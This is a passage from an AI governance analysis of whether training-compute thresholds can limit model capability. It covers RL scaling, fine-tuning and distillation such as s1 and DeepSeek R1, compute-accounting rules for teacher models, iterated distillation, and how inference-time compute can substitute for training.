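The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models changed little for years and then fell quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, despite being nearly three years apart. He concludes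 that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. He adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons between models from before and after the change. All four models in the table were released with the change or after it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the same effect across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the losses of their base models, then fitted an equation that predicts each model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, range 35 to 75%) did not depend on better pretraining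 as measured by loss. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or web text.

If this held for the leading closed models, freezing pretraining loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is not sure it would hold, especially if developers who could no longer improve pretraining put all their effort into other methods. His estimate also includes distillation, which may have contributed a lot because developers of open-weight models can distill stronger closed models.

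### How well RL scales

Ord argues that RL has given large gains only because developers started from almost no RL compute, and that further gains will require far more of it. His evidence comes from charts OpenAI published with o1 and o3. On o1's chart, 100 times as much RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model think for 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. RL therefore needed about twice as many orders of magnitude of additional compute for the same improvement. On o3's chart, which covers a wider range, 10,000 times as much RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

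Ord suggests the reason is that each score contains little information. In pretraining, every token gives the model something to learn from. In RL, the model may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single mark, right or wrong, which is at most one bit. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

A constant disadvantage of that size would make RL need more compute at every level, but it would not make the returns diminish any faster. Ord's explanation works only if the information per FLOP falls as training continues. There is some evidence that it does, since R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout its training and each mark therefore took more compute.

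Ord extends the argument to compare RL with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more pretraining, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, helps about as much as 1,000 times more thinking. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking does, the same step would take a million times more RL. This reasoning is rough, and one of the estimates comes from AI systems that play a board game.

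The point about compute is more certain. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds only 9% to the total. If RL and pretraining use equal amounts, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord wrote in October 2025 that the leading companies were probably close to this point, and that one more tenfold increase would be the last to add relatively little to total compute.

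A larger experiment appeared in the same month. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip hours comparing ways to do RL, and combined the best choices into a recipe they called ScaleRL. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve in the RL compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate before RL and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% reaches 40% at C_mid, about 56% with ten times that compute, and 59.6% with a hundred times. Ord's straight lines would be the middle part of such a curve.

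ScaleRL makes RL more predictable. The researchers could fit a curve to the early part of a run and forecast the rest, up to 100,000 chip hours, much as developers had done with scaling laws for pretraining. But the curve also implies that any one run levels off, which is in a sense worse for RL than the slow but steady gains Ord described.

Some design choices changed the ceiling, though many affected only how quickly a run approached it. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% with almost no extra compute. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and surpassed the smaller one's performance with about a sixth as much RL compute. A developer can therefore raise the ceiling by pretraining a better model or by improving the RL method, and a cap on pretraining would restrict only the first. The study mainly tested mathematics problems similar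 to those in training, so it gives less evidence about general ability.

RL's share of training compute has grown quickly. Epoch found that compute for reasoning training rose about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, RL compute goes from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in under a year. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart that showed about equal amounts of the two for Grok 4. Once RL matches pretraining, it can only grow as fast as a company's supply of chips, unless the company takes compute away from pretraining or, like Cursor, builds on a model someone else pretrained.

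OpenAI's return to pretraining in 2026 is roughly what Ord's argument predicts, since a company should go back to pretraining once RL requires a lot of compute. A simpler explanation, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the timing is only weak evidence about RL.

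The growth of RL has mixed effects on compute limits. When RL took 1% of the compute, its gains barely showed up in the compute total under any counting rule. When RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a law that counts both gives a total twice as high as one that counts only pretraining. California's rule counts RL, so it becomes considerably better than a pretraining cap. But it still counts every FLOP equally, even though a FLOP of early RL may add far more capability than a FLOP of late pretraining.

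### Whether RL creates abilities or draws them out

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL enables a model to solve problems that its base model cannot. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The RL-trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given tens or hundreds.

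An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After RL, it has a 95% chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves 1 on average and the trained model 76. With 256 attempts at each, the base model solves about 92 and the trained model 80. RL has made the model much more reliable on most problems but unable to solve some that it could occasionally solve before. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods mostly increase the likelihood of reasoning the base model could already produce.

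This is plausible because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model has written. It also fits the views of people who work on these systems. Pachocki describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from pretraining, and Raschka writes that post-training lets a model access knowledge it already has.

One reply is that pass@k overstates the base model's reasoning ability because it counts lucky guesses. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. By that measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME at every number of attempts tested. This weakens the finding that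 base models overtake trained ones when given enough attempts, although a base model could still reason correctly on rare occasions.

Another reply is that the earlier training runs were too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the model learned to solve problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Training on easier problems can help a model occasionally solve harder ones, and RL can then reinforce those successes too. However, the starting model had already learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek's R1, and it might have solved some of the problems it failed if given more attempts.

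The evidence so far, largely from small open models, suggests that short RL runs mostly draw out existing abilities and that longer ones can sometimes extend them. The leading models have had far more RL than any in these studies, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on them because the companies do not release the base versions.

The difference between the two is also less sharp in practice than it sounds. A person can use the one correct answer in 256 only if they can recognize it, and small improvements in reliability at each step compound over a long task. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task in 0.5% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 61%. So even if a developer had only drawn out an existing ability at each step, the resulting model could do a job that its base model would almost never complete.

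If RL only draws out abilities the base model already has, a cap on pretraining does limit what models can eventually do. That limit is higher than a model's performance suggests when a regulator tests it, because someone may later bring out more ability with a small amount of RL. A regulator would have to base the cap on what the best future RL could achieve with a given base model. ScaleRL's forecasts do not help much with this, since they apply to one method and require data from the early part of a run.

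If RL creates abilities, there may be no level of pretraining that is safe by itself. A developer could keep adding capability to a permitted base model for as long as it had chips and problems with checkable answers. The cap would have to include RL compute, weighted by how much capability it adds.

The best results so far have come from combining strong pretraining with heavy RL. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) quotes OpenAI's figures of about 0.91 for GPT-4's loss and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This suggests that a strict cap on pretraining would hold back the most advanced abilities, at least for a time. Such a cap would do less to limit abilities that RL can bring out of existing base models, including those whose weights anyone can download.

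## Fine-tuning, distillation and synthetic data: building on models that already exist

A developer who starts from an existing model benefits from the compute already used to train it, often by another company. Fine-tuning and distillation are therefore the ways to add capability under a training-compute limit that need the least additional compute. In early 2025, two groups of researchers each turned an ordinary open-weight model into a strong mathematical reasoner with at most a thousand training examples, and one of them finished the training in 26 minutes. These methods mainly help weaker models catch up with stronger ones. Going beyond the best existing model is harder, and may require a cycle in which each model helps to train its successor.

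### Reasoning from a thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning. They collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google Gemini reasoning model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They cut the set to 1,000 by dropping badly formatted examples and most of the questions that two Qwen models could already answer, then choosing from the rest to cover 50 subject areas, with a preference for long chains of reasoning.

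Fine-tuning on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50%. The score reached 56.7% when the researchers extended the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had scored 44.6%. The gain on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, was smaller, from 49% to 59.6%, well short of o1-preview's 73.3%.

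The whole run took about 7 chip hours. At the H100's rated speed of roughly 990 trillion operations per second, that is at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/400,000 of the EU's threshold. It is also far below one third of the original model's training compute, the level at which the EU treats a company as the provider of a modified model.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples to raise the same Qwen model's AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. The two papers probably report different starting scores because Muennighoff and colleagues gave the model one attempt at each problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. A gap of a few points between the two finished models therefore means little.

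The choice of examples mattered much more than their number. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on 100,000 competition problems with worked solutions from a standard dataset, its AIME score fell to 6.5%. Fine-tuning it instead on 114,000 examples written by DeepSeek's R1 raised the score to 50.2%. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave a score of 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% but took 394 chip hours rather than 7.

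Only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 training set were correct, so the model can't have been learning mainly from the answers. It seems to have picked up the habit of reasoning at length and checking its work. Both groups concluded that the pretrained model could already reason and that the examples only activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the s1 result.

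Ye and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same architecture and size but weaker pretraining data in mathematics and code. It scored only 10% on AIME and about 60% on MATH500, a set of easier competition problems on which the newer model scored 94.8%. The two models also differ in their earlier post-training, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining, but it supports the view that a few examples work only when pretraining has already covered the subject well. A regulator testing Qwen2.5 in 2024 would have seen no sign that 7 chip hours of further training could double its score.

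The 7 chip hours don't include preparing the examples. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems, used a model with 7 billion parameters to remove the easy ones, and then ran stronger reasoning models on the rest. If the small model had written one answer of 1,000 tokens to each of 10 million problems, that alone would have taken 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than five times the compute of the s1 training run. Anyone who downloads the finished dataset avoids this computation too.

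### Expressing the gains as pretraining compute

Epoch AI's researchers measured the benefit of reasoning training as a compute-equivalent gain, a metric from an earlier survey of post-training, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The gain from a technique is C′ / C, where C is the model's actual training compute and C′ is the training compute the same kind of model would need to reach the improved score without the technique.

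Davidson and colleagues applied this to published results. Most of the techniques they studied had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. The table gives some of their estimates for techniques that change the weights.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining |
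|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 on some tests | About 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | About 10% |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own coding solutions, after checking them | More than 22 on coding puzzles | About 0.04% |
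| Learning to follow instructions from human examples and ratings | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. If extra pretraining barely improves a model at some task, a modest improvement from fine-tuning corresponds to an enormous multiple of compute. One of the survey's estimates, for a mathematics test, was 1.2 million. A gain of 20 on one test also doesn't make a model as useful as one with 20 times the pretraining, which would be better at nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues considered their individual estimates noisy but the overall picture informative. They did not try to predict how the gains would change with larger models.

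Later estimates, such as the roughly tenfold gain for reasoning models, have stayed in the same range. A fine-tuning run like s1's still uses extremely little compute, but the amount used for RL has grown since 2023 and is no longer negligible.

Davidson and colleagues also saw a difficulty for regulators, because many people can afford to fine-tune a frontier model but only a few companies can afford to pretrain one. They suggested that developers apply safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, to allow for what others might add later by fine-tuning.

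### Learning from a teacher

The s1 and LIMO models learned from text that stronger models had written, so they are small-scale examples of distillation. In another form of distillation, the student model learns from the teacher's probabilities.

Before it picks a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after the words "The patient has a", the teacher gives 60% to "fever", 30% to "cough" and 10% to "rash", and then happens to pick "fever". The teacher's text contains only the word "fever", so a student trained on the probabilities gets extra information, such as that "cough" was also a reasonable choice, half as likely as "fever".

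In the first case, training reduces the loss

L = −log q(x)

where x is the token the teacher picked and q(x) is the probability the student gave it. In the second, it reduces

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and p(v) is the teacher's probability for it. The student gets more information from each token and can learn from fewer of them. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example from 2019 that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models in a similar way from a much larger one called Behemoth.

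A developer generally needs to run the teacher itself to learn from the full set of probabilities, so this kind of distillation mostly happens inside one company or with an open-weight teacher. Learning from text doesn't require this, because a developer can get the text by using a commercial model or downloading a published dataset.

DeepSeek used text to pass R1's abilities on to several small models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that it fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues list the Qwen model's scores as 72.6% on AIME 2024 and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 79.8% and 71.5% for R1. DeepSeek also tried training the same base model directly with RL, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the distilled version did better.

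This is expected, since RL does little for a model that rarely writes a good answer. A teacher supplies complete solutions, and the student learns something from every token. The teacher, a much larger model, already searched for those solutions during its RL run, so the student doesn't have to repeat the search.

The teacher's ability usually limits what distillation can achieve. The s1 model came close to its Gemini teacher's 60% on AIME but did not pass it, and Davidson and colleagues note that learning from a stronger model cannot improve the strongest model. A student of several specialists, such as DeepSeek's V4, may still have a broader range of abilities than any one of its teachers. On the whole, though, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level of capability that another model has already reached. A compute limit that ignores distillation will therefore misjudge models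 just behind the frontier more than those at the frontier.

### Three ways to count a distilled model

Suppose a company repeats DeepSeek's distillation, training a student with 32 billion parameters for one pass through the data. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a set of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. The teacher has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

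| What the regulator counts | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The student's fine-tuning | 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) | 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| The teacher's writing of the examples | 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| The teacher's pretraining | 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The totals exclude the pretraining of the student's base model, which another company did, and the teacher's RL, which would add at most a few percent to the last row.

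Counting only the compute used to fine-tune the student gives a figure 12,000 times below the EU's threshold. The figure would be the same if human tutors or a much weaker model had written the examples. It doesn't reflect the quality of the teacher, which is what made the student good, so a company with access to an excellent teacher gets a better model with no increase in its counted compute.

If a regulator also counted the compute used to write the examples, the total would reflect the teacher's size but not its ability. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same number of active parameters, so they use about the same compute to write 4.3 billion tokens, although R1 is far better at reasoning. The total would also depend on how many wrong answers the company discards. DeepSeek had its model write several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones. If it needed four answers for each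 one it kept, writing them took 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is more than the student's training. A better teacher gets more answers right and needs fewer attempts, so the regulator would record less compute for its student.

Adding the teacher's pretraining makes the total almost 3,000 times larger. The total would be nearly as large if the student were tiny or learned from only 817 examples. The method also counts some runs twice. DeepSeek-V3 learned part of its reasoning from R1, which DeepSeek built on V3's base model, so a regulator who added R1's full training compute to V3's would count the base model's pretraining once for each.

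It can even be hard to identify a model's teachers. DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-R1* that it pretrained V3's base model on web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. But it observed that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. If every source of training text counted as a teacher, some of OpenAI's compute would count towards most models trained on the recent web. This also complicates disputes between companies about copying, since a model that answers like a rival's may have learned from the rival's outputs through deliberate distillation or from copies that other people posted online.

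In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a rule that avoids some of these results. A developer would count all the resources it uses to develop the final system, including the training of its own teacher models and the outputs it buys from other companies. It would leave out resources that anyone can get for free, such as open-weight models and public datasets. Casper and colleagues call the failure to count a teacher's training the "distillation loophole" and find it in the recommendations of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines, by contrast, favoured counting teachers.

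They exempt free resources partly because records of how people made them are often poor, and partly because a free model already gives everyone a certain level of capability without any effort, so there is little point in regulating a company for reaching it. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as free, they suggest still counting the developer's own recent releases, such as those from the six months before the new project began. Companies with a formal agreement to work together would count as one developer.

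Under this rule, the company in the example could download R1's examples and report only 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, whereas DeepSeek would have to include the training of R1. That seems fair for a law that picks out models for closer examination, since R1 is available to everyone. The rule works less well for a treaty meant to hold capability below a fixed level, because each new open-weight release raises the capability that developers can start from with no recorded compute of their own.

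Casper and colleagues also want a separate threshold for money. A company that buys a teacher model's outputs from another developer knows what it paid for them but not how much compute they took. Using both thresholds would make it harder for a company to hide a large project by shifting its spending between chips and purchases. Neither threshold is likely to cover a run as small as s1's.

### Data written by models

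Synthetic data is a broader category than distillation, because a developer can use it in pretraining and can have a model write text for itself. The compute involved depends mostly on the size of the model doing the writing. If the writer has T parameters and the model in training has S, each token takes 2T FLOP to write and 6S to learn from. When a fraction f of the training tokens is synthetic, and the developer uses each of them once,

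compute for writing / compute for training = (T / S) × f / 3

If the model generating the text is the same size as the model being trained, and all the training text is synthetic, generating it takes a third as much compute as training on it. If the generating model is ten times larger, synthetic text needs to make up only 7.5% of the training tokens for the ratio of generation compute to training compute to reach 25%. That is about the ratio for phi-4, whose synthetic data came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. A developer who generates text and then discards the poor samples will use more compute on generation.

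Developers have turned to synthetic data partly because good human writing is running short. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) quotes court documents indicating that Meta's Llama 3 team used LibGen, an illegal library of copyrighted books, because they could not match GPT-4 without it. The web held far more text than anyone had trained on, so the shortage was apparently of high-quality text.

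A developer can improve the quality of training data by using more inference-time compute. A model can write many proofs or programs, and software can pick out the correct ones. For essays, where no such check exists, a model could revise each draft several times, grade the results and keep only the best. It could also grade human writing and remove the weaker documents from the training set.

Automatically checking synthetic data can improve a model more than generating the data does. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a small model on coding solutions from a larger one. With unchecked solutions, the small model's success rate on programming puzzles rose from 7.5% to 21.5%. When the researchers first ran the solutions and kept only those that worked, it rose to 38.2%. Running a short program takes almost no computation compared with running a language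 model, so more than half of the gain came from a step that would add almost nothing to a FLOP count, however broad the counting rule.

The apparent inconsistency with the s1 result, where nearly half the solutions were wrong, probably arises because the two student models had to learn different things. Qwen2.5 already had a lot of mathematical knowledge and had to learn a style of working, while the small coding model had to learn which programs work.

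Synthetic data in pretraining is less of a problem for compute limits than one might expect. Ord thinks its main effect is to let developers resume enlarging their pretraining runs after they have run out of good text, and a FLOP threshold is best at catching larger runs. The threshold still doesn't account for text quality, and better text can make a model more capable with the same N and D.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

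Ord is more concerned about developers repeating the process. A model gives better answers when it thinks for a long time than when it answers immediately. A developer can train a successor to give those better answers immediately, then let the successor think for a long time and use its still better answers to train the next model. Researchers call this method iterated distillation and amplification, because each round amplifies a model by giving it more inference-time compute and then distils the result into a successor. The successor does not need a separate, stronger model as its teacher, because it learns from an amplified version of its predecessor.

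The method has worked very well in the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with a network that estimated, from a given position, which moves a skilled player would choose and who would win. DeepMind combined it with a search program that called the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, and had this stronger combination play 25,000 games against itself. It then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the winners of the games. The improved network made the next search better, and DeepMind repeated the cycle.

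After 36 hours, the system was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days, with an Elo rating of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. So distillation had put a professional's skill into the network, but the system still needed a lot of computation during each game to reach its full strength.

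For a language model, long chains of reasoning would replace the search. Ord cautions that this may not work. Progress could stop after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger network or take too long. Go also has the advantage over most subjects that its rules determine who has won. Mathematics and programming come close to this, so a developer would probably get much further with the cycle there than in law or politics, where a model could learn to imitate its own mistakes.

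DeepSeek's work on R1 included something like a single round. After one stage of RL, DeepSeek had the model write several answers to each problem, kept the correct ones, and used them in training the next version. The AIME score rose from 74% to 78.1%, and a final stage of RL brought it to 79.8%. The gain was real but small, and R1-Zero had already scored 77.9% before any of these steps. DeepSeek was mainly trying to make the model's output readable and the model more generally useful, and it mixed in other data, so this is only weak evidence about how much a developer could gain from a determined attempt.

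Such a round could take little compute. Suppose a model of R1's size writes 16 answers for every one the developer keeps, and the kept answers again total 4.3 billion tokens. Generating the answers takes 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP and training on the kept ones takes 9.6 × 10²⁰, for a total of about 6.1 × 10²¹. Ten rounds would use less than 2% as much compute as pretraining the model. A developer aiming at much harder problems would need longer answers and more attempts, which could make the total many times higher. Even then, compute would be a poor measure of the result, since ten rounds that produced no improvement would use as much as ten that worked.

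A company could also go through many rounds before anyone outside knew. Ord points out that the EU's rules require oversight only when a company deploys a model. He recommends that companies disclose the capabilities of their internal models and any immediate plans to increase them.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written as part of a fellowship with MIRI's governance team, looks for signs of this cycle in public data. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and ten rounds of the size described earlier would fit within that limit.

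Part of his evidence is that the number of active parameters in models has fallen by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla rule, or by half every 15 months, which makes models cheaper to run. A developer who wanted to generate huge amounts of training data would choose this kind of model.

He also found that running a model at a fixed level of performance has become much cheaper. For several levels of performance on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of capability tests, he identified the cheapest model that had reached each level by a given date. He then multiplied its price per token by the number of tokens it needed to complete the tests. This cost fell by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate, a set of reasoning examples that costs $1 million to generate would cost about $14,000 a year later. The figure is very uncertain. A weighted average of the same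 trends gives a factor of 32,000 a year, or 27 if the level most affected by an outlier is excluded.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for the cycle are clearly in place, but his data cannot show directly whether any laboratory is running it. His evidence fits other explanations equally well. For example, a company with millions of customers wants small models that are cheap to run, whether or not it uses them to write training data.

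The 73-fold fall in cost applies to a fixed level of performance, so it measures how quickly last year's best answers become cheap. That greatly helps a developer who is catching up by distillation. A developer at the frontier needs answers better than any existing model gives without extended reasoning, and those can remain expensive even as the price of weaker answers falls sharply.

Small models may also be limited in what they can learn. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that below a certain size a model cannot learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity. If that applies here, a developer who keeps distilling better answers into the same small network will eventually have to build a larger one. Training it would take more compute, so a FLOP threshold would be more likely to cover it.

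## Inference-time compute: how far more thinking can replace more training

A trained model usually does better on a hard task when it uses more computation, and none of that computation counts towards a training-compute threshold. Current evidence suggests that a model trained with a tenth of a larger model's compute can sometimes match it by using roughly 5 to 14 times as much compute on each task. This substitution works only over a limited range. It extends furthest on tasks where a program can check the answer, and it fails on problems far beyond the smaller model's ability.

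### Ways to use more compute on one task

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to let a model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. It can break the problem into steps, notice mistakes and change its approach. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes many independent attempts at the same problem and some procedure picks one. Best-of-N sampling takes the attempt that a checker scores highest, while majority voting takes the most common answer.

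Search combines the two. In a method called tree of thought, the model writes several possible next steps, scores them and continues from the promising ones. Search is much older than language models. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million positions a second, using hand-written rules to skip unpromising ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo examined far fewer, because its trained networks steered the search towards good moves.

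An agent alternates between reasoning and acting. Its scaffold runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and keeps a record of the work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a simple scaffold of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier part and continued from the summary, so a single attempt could run to tens of millions of tokens. Other scaffolds run several copies of a model, with one dividing up the work and others doing or checking parts of it.

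Tools can add capability with very little training or inference compute. A model that can run a short program gets the exact result of a long calculation almost at once, whereas writing out the arithmetic might take thousands of tokens and still produce a wrong answer.

The compute for a long chain of reasoning grows faster than its length, because the model has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the approximate total as

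FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2 × (number of layers) × (attention width) × (context length)

where the attention width is the size of the vectors that the model uses to relate tokens. Take a model with 32 billion parameters, 64 layers and an attention width of 5,120. When it has 10,000 tokens of earlier text, the second term adds about 10% to the cost of the next token. With 100,000 tokens, it doubles the cost. Ten short attempts therefore take less compute than one long attempt with the same total number of tokens.

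### Why repeated attempts need a way to recognize success

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once is 9.6% in 10 independent attempts, 63% in 100 and more than 99.9% in 1,000. If its success rate is 0.01%, 1,000 attempts give only a 9.5% chance, and if the rate is zero, no number of attempts helps.

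The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct. An attempt picked at random will still be correct only 1% of the time, however many attempts there are. A perfect checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, achieves the full theoretical gain because it finds a correct attempt whenever there is one.

Many checkers are imperfect. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 1,000 attempts produce about 10 correct answers and about 10 wrong ones that the checker accepts, so an accepted answer is right about half the time. If the chance is 0.1%, only about 1 in 11 accepted answers is correct. More attempts do not improve these odds, so a harder problem needs a more accurate checker. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly finds, using a simplified mathematical model, that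 extra samples are a better use of compute than extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough, and that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Majority voting needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10%, a vote over many samples will almost always pick the right answer. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, adding samples makes that answer more likely to win.

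McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models benefit from being told whether their answers are correct. The models could submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects. Their success rate rose by 25.2 percentage points between the first submission and the last when they were told whether each submission was correct, and by 9.3 points when they were not. Even the lower figure is generous, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was right, whether or not the model could have identified it. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most of their tests.

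Success at hacking is easy to check, because an attack on a computer system either works or fails. Repeated attempts may therefore help more with this dangerous ability than with, say, legal advice.

### Ord's argument that a model can exceed its threshold

Toby Ord argues that someone could run a model from below a compute threshold until it performs like one from above it. In his essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, from early 2025, he offered a rule of thumb:

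effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and the largest training run that MIRI's draft treaty would permit. With 10,000 times as much inference, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10²⁷, well above the American thresholds. The factor of 0.7 is the middle of the range in the studies he draws on, which found that 10 times as much inference was worth 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. That range would put the result anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

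A small company or a criminal group could afford to multiply inference compute by 10,000 for a single task. A 10,000-token answer from DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP, so 10,000 times as much is about 10¹⁹ FLOP, around a millionth of the compute used to pretrain the model. That would cost $7 at the price Heim and Koessler estimated for training. The real cost would be several times higher because chips work less efficiently when they generate text.

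Nobody could do this for every customer, since it would take 10,000 times as many chips. Ord therefore expects the problem to appear first on a small number of important tasks, where someone might multiply the compute by 100,000. The extra compute limits a new ability's effects for a while. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach some level, its developer can run only 1% as many copies as it could of an equally capable model that doesn't need the extra inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this burden may be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

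Ord acknowledged from the start that more thinking eventually stops helping. Many techniques at the time reached a plateau, so a model like GPT-4 might not have benefited from most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. He also pointed out that developers were raising the plateau. OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

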